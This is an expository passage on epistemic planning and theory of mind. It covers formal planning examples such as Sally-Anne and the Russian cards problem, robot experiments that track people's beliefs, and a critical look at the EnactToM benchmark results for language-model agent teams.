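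In the correction case, Anne has already moved the marble and Sally is about to fetch it. Opening the basket would also show Sally her mistake, but the goal includes $\neg r$, so Anne has to tell her first. This plan works only if the planner can revise beliefs. Under ordinary product update, telling Sally would make her believe everything, which the condition $\neg B_S\,t$ excludes. Anne instead has to put the marble back secretly, which makes Sally's belief true again by luck, wait for her to return, and move the marble again while she watches.

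The plan that keeps Sally mistaken has the same two actions as the plan that prevents the error, in the opposite order. The planner can find it without a concept of deception, because it only checks which formulas hold after each action. The order of the actions also determined who remained ignorant in the coin-box plan. If Anne does not know whether Sally is watching through the window, a planner that works from Anne's point of view will reject the plan to keep Sally mistaken, because it fails in one of the worlds Anne considers possible.

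### The birthday present

Many secrets are harmless. In Bolander's example of the father who collects a present from the post office, the present is supposed to be a surprise, so the goal gets one more condition. Let $h$ stand for "the father is at home", $g$ for "he has the present" and $w$ for "the present is wrapped". With $D$ for the daughter, the goal is

$$h \land g \land w \land \neg K_D\,g.$$

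The original plan was to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. Bolander now makes wrapping an action that only people in the same place observe, while everyone else believes that nothing happened. Nobody can wrap a present without having it, so if the daughter is at home and sees her father wrapping it, she learns $g$ and the goal fails. The father therefore has to wrap the present at the post office before going home. If the daughter is out, either order works.

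This solution assumes that she notices nothing when he walks in with a parcel. In Bolander's description, going home changes only the father's position. A modeller who thinks she would see the parcel has to add that to the action, and the father would then need a way to hide it.

The goal requires only that the daughter does not know her father has bought a present, so it holds if she wrongly believes that he has bought nothing or if she suspects a present but is not sure. Anne's goal $x \land B_S\,t$ is more demanding, and no plan achieves it if Sally is cautious and allows for hidden moves.

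Even an innocent action can create a false belief. When there are two post offices, the father can phone an employee at one of them to ask whether the parcel is there. An employee at the other office, who does not hear the call, still believes that the father does not know where his parcel is.

Suppose the father tells the employee only that he wants the parcel, without asking about it. If she adopts his goal, she can work out that he needs to know where the parcel is and tell him.

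### Plans that nobody agrees on

In this kind of cooperation, called implicit coordination, agents share a goal but do not agree on a plan beforehand. Each acts so that the next can see what to do. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea.

In their example, another Anne is going on holiday and wants her friend Bob to be able to use her apartment. She could put the key under the doormat, and Bob could take it and open the door. But Bob doesn't know that the key is there, so Anne cannot expect him to look under the mat unless she also phones to tell him.

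To see how a planner finds this out, suppose the key is already under the mat, written $m$, and the goal is for Bob to have it, written $b$. There are two worlds, the actual one, where $m$ is true, and one where it is false. Anne knows which is actual, but Bob does not. Bob's only action is to try to take the key. If it is under the mat, he gets it, and otherwise nothing happens.

In the actual world this action makes $b$ true, so by the usual definition "Bob tries to take the key" is a plan. It is even a plan from Anne's point of view, because she knows where the key is. From Bob's point of view it may fail, because he also considers possible the world without the key.

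The new definition therefore takes the point of view of whoever acts next. Let $((a))\,\varphi$ mean that action $a$ is possible and that $\varphi$ holds afterwards. A sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is an implicitly coordinated plan for the goal $\gamma$ if

$$K_{1}((a_1))\,K_{2}((a_2)) \cdots K_{n}((a_n))\,\gamma,$$

where $K_1$ stands for the knowledge of the agent who performs $a_1$, and so on. Each agent must know, when its turn comes, that its action is possible and that the rest of the plan will succeed.

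Bob's attempt alone fails this test, because $K_{\mathit{Bob}}((\mathit{take}))\,b$ is false. If Anne can phone him, the planner can put her call first. The call removes the world without the key, and the test succeeds:

$$K_{\mathit{Anne}}((\mathit{call}))\,K_{\mathit{Bob}}((\mathit{take}))\,b.$$

Anne only has to tell Bob where the key is. She doesn't have to ask him to take it, because he has the same goal and can work out the remaining step himself.

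All arrows in this framework satisfy S5, so Bob can be ignorant but not mistaken. If he wrongly believed that the key was under a flowerpot, Anne would have to correct him, and the planner would need a logic of belief and a way to revise beliefs.

An agent may not know which plan will work until another agent has acted. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can pass it only to agent 2, and only the agent holding the letter can read the name on it. At first, only agent 1 knows that passing the letter twice will get it to agent 3. Agent 2 learns this after receiving the letter and reading the name. Agent 2 can also plan in advance to keep the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and otherwise pass it on.

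The same method can keep a third party ignorant. In the Russian cards problem, Alice and Bob get three cards each from a pack numbered 0 to 6, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Bob have to tell each other their cards in public without revealing to Eve who holds any single card. Engesser and colleagues let Alice begin by naming five possible hands, one of which is hers, and let Bob answer by naming Eve's card. Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, which leaves 46,376 possible announcements for her. After about two hours the planner had her say that her hand was one of

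012, 034, 156, 236, 245.

Each of the four false hands contains at least one of Bob's cards, so he can rule them all out. Eve can rule out only two. If she holds card 3, for example, 012, 156 and 245 remain, and every other card is in at least one of these hands but not in all three.

The planner was fast on simpler problems. It took five seconds on average to plan for 50 agents who could pass letters to their neighbours and learn the addressee on receipt. When agents could check only whether a letter was addressed to them, plans had to branch, and planning for 30 agents took 39 seconds.

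Engesser and colleagues leave one problem unsolved. Because nobody decides whose turn it is, two agents may start incompatible plans. Each must then replan, and they may keep undoing each other's steps forever, even though a solution exists at every point.

### Robots that track what people believe

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) describes a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati as the first systematic attempt to bring psychologists' models of theory of mind into robotics. Some later robots could pass the Sally-Anne task by keeping a separate record of what each person had seen, but they tracked only first-order beliefs.

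Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put Bolander's "who sees whom" method on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. Two cameras beside the robot recorded the table and the people. The robot worked in four stages:

1. Image-recognition programs found faces, bodies and hands, and read the printed markers on the cubes and boxes.
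2. Simple rules turned these observations into events. For example, a hand close to a cube meant that the person had picked it up.
3. The robot treated each event as an action and updated its epistemic state. People in the room saw the action, and people who had left believed that nothing had happened.
4. To answer a question such as "Where does A believe the red cube is?", it looked for the box $y$ that made $B_A\,\mathit{In}(\mathit{red}, y)$ true.

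Dissing and Bolander ran 25 experiments in which 50 people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne. The robot identified the false belief correctly every time. In most experiments, however, it missed at least one action, usually because a participant moved a cube so fast that the image blurred, and the participants had to repeat the action. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the robot's reasoning works, but without the repetitions it would often have reasoned from an incorrect record of events.

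They also gave the robot a second-order task that they had first devised on paper. A, B and C are in the room, and the red cube is in box 1. The story continues as follows:

1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but B is right only by luck. A thinks that nobody touched the cube during the first absence and knows that B missed the last move, so A believes that B believes the cube is in box 1. The robot gave this answer without any task-specific programming. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

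The robot could also use what it tracked to help people. If someone reached for a box, it took this as a sign that they wanted one of the cubes they believed to be inside. It then looked for a cube $y$ such that

$$\neg\mathit{In}(y, \mathit{box}) \land B_i\,\mathit{In}(y, \mathit{box}).$$

Dissing and Bolander's robot told a person where the cube really was if the person had a false belief about its location, and otherwise it said nothing. The goal is the same as when a planner corrects Sally before she opens the basket, but the robot followed a fixed rule instead of searching for a plan. Dissing and Bolander thought staying silent was as important as correcting people, because a robot that keeps telling people what they already know is a nuisance.

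The system had three main limits:

- It could not represent how a person recovers from a false belief. The robot could say where the cube was, but its logic had no sound way to work out what the person believed afterwards.
- It assumed that the robot itself was always right. If the cameras missed a move, the robot had a false belief and no means of discovering it.
- It assumed that everybody in the room saw everybody else and noticed who came and went, so a Sally who watched in secret through the window was beyond it.

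Later work has added planning. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that repeatedly perceives the situation, computes an implicitly coordinated plan and acts on it. They demonstrated the robot in tasks it had to solve together with a person.

*Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a robot that plans its behaviour in advance for the situations that may arise. It can answer a person's questions, tell them a fact they are missing, or carry out an action where they can see it, as Anne does when she waits for Sally. The experiments were preliminary.

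### Language models that must act on what others know

A language model can choose its next action from a description of the situation, without computing epistemic states. *EnactToM* (May 2026) tests whether teams of such agents act sensibly given what their teammates know. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, and most involve three agents. Every agent receives some private information, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. In half the tasks, agents also have private aims.

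A task's goal combines physical conditions with formulas about knowledge, nested up to three deep. In the earlier bowl task, a cabinet must be open and agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table. The second condition is written $K_0 K_1\,q$, where $q$ is "the bowl is on the table". The translation into classical planning has separate messages for "$q$ is true" and "agent 1 knows $q$", and an action by which agent 1, who is in the room, comes to know $q$ once the bowl is on the table. In one plan that solves the translated task, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, sees it there and sends both messages, while somebody opens the cabinet.

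No action in this example removes knowledge, so if somebody secretly moved the bowl afterwards, agent 0 would still count as knowing that it was on the table. The translation therefore covers agents who lack information but not agents who, like Sally, hold a false belief.

The planner also sees everyone's private information. This is too lenient by the standard of implicit coordination, because a plan may exist that no agent knows enough to start. As a second check, agents had to complete each task when they all had everyone's private information. Success shows that the physical work is feasible, but not that the permitted messages are enough for agents who start with only their own private information.

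A team completes a task if the physical conditions hold at the end. The formulas about knowledge do not affect this result. They supply questions that each agent answers afterwards, such as what another agent thinks about the fridge. The table gives the average success rate over three runs for the four models without missing runs:

| Model | Tasks completed, standard set | Tasks completed, hard set | Questions passed, standard set | Questions passed, hard set |
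|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 34.2% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models tested completed any hard task in all three runs. The paper concludes that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably act on it. The results on the hard set support this, but in the standard set both Gemini models completed more tasks than they passed questions.

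Part of the gap also comes from how the tasks were chosen. The program that wrote them started mostly from examples that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were among the seven models tested. The program also accepted a new task only if a model failed it with partial information. The questions were not filtered this way. The sample is small too. Each set officially has 150 tasks, but the published percentages are possible only if about 40 from each set counted. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026.

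The paper attributes 37 of the 40 failures it analyzes to poor coordination over who knew what. In one task, the team had to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet, and only agent 0 knew which. Agent 0 worked on other things for 15 turns, while agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and told agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 sent the right cabinet number, the others had no messages left and the episode was almost over. Agent 0 needed to tell the others before they acted, as Anne does when she corrects Sally.

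In another task, an agent wasted attempts to message a teammate it could not reach, then sent an unimportant fact to the one it could reach. Other agents asked partners to work in rooms the partners could not enter.

Eight of the 40 cases fit the explanation less well. In these, an agent did the physical job but did not make sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. In the paper's example, an agent opened a fridge and told nobody. But completion depends only on physical conditions, so this silence alone cannot have caused the failure.

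A separate comparison gives better evidence that coordination is the obstacle. The private information normally contains facts and restrictions but no instructions. When the task writers could also include instructions, such as whom to ask and what to pass on, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.
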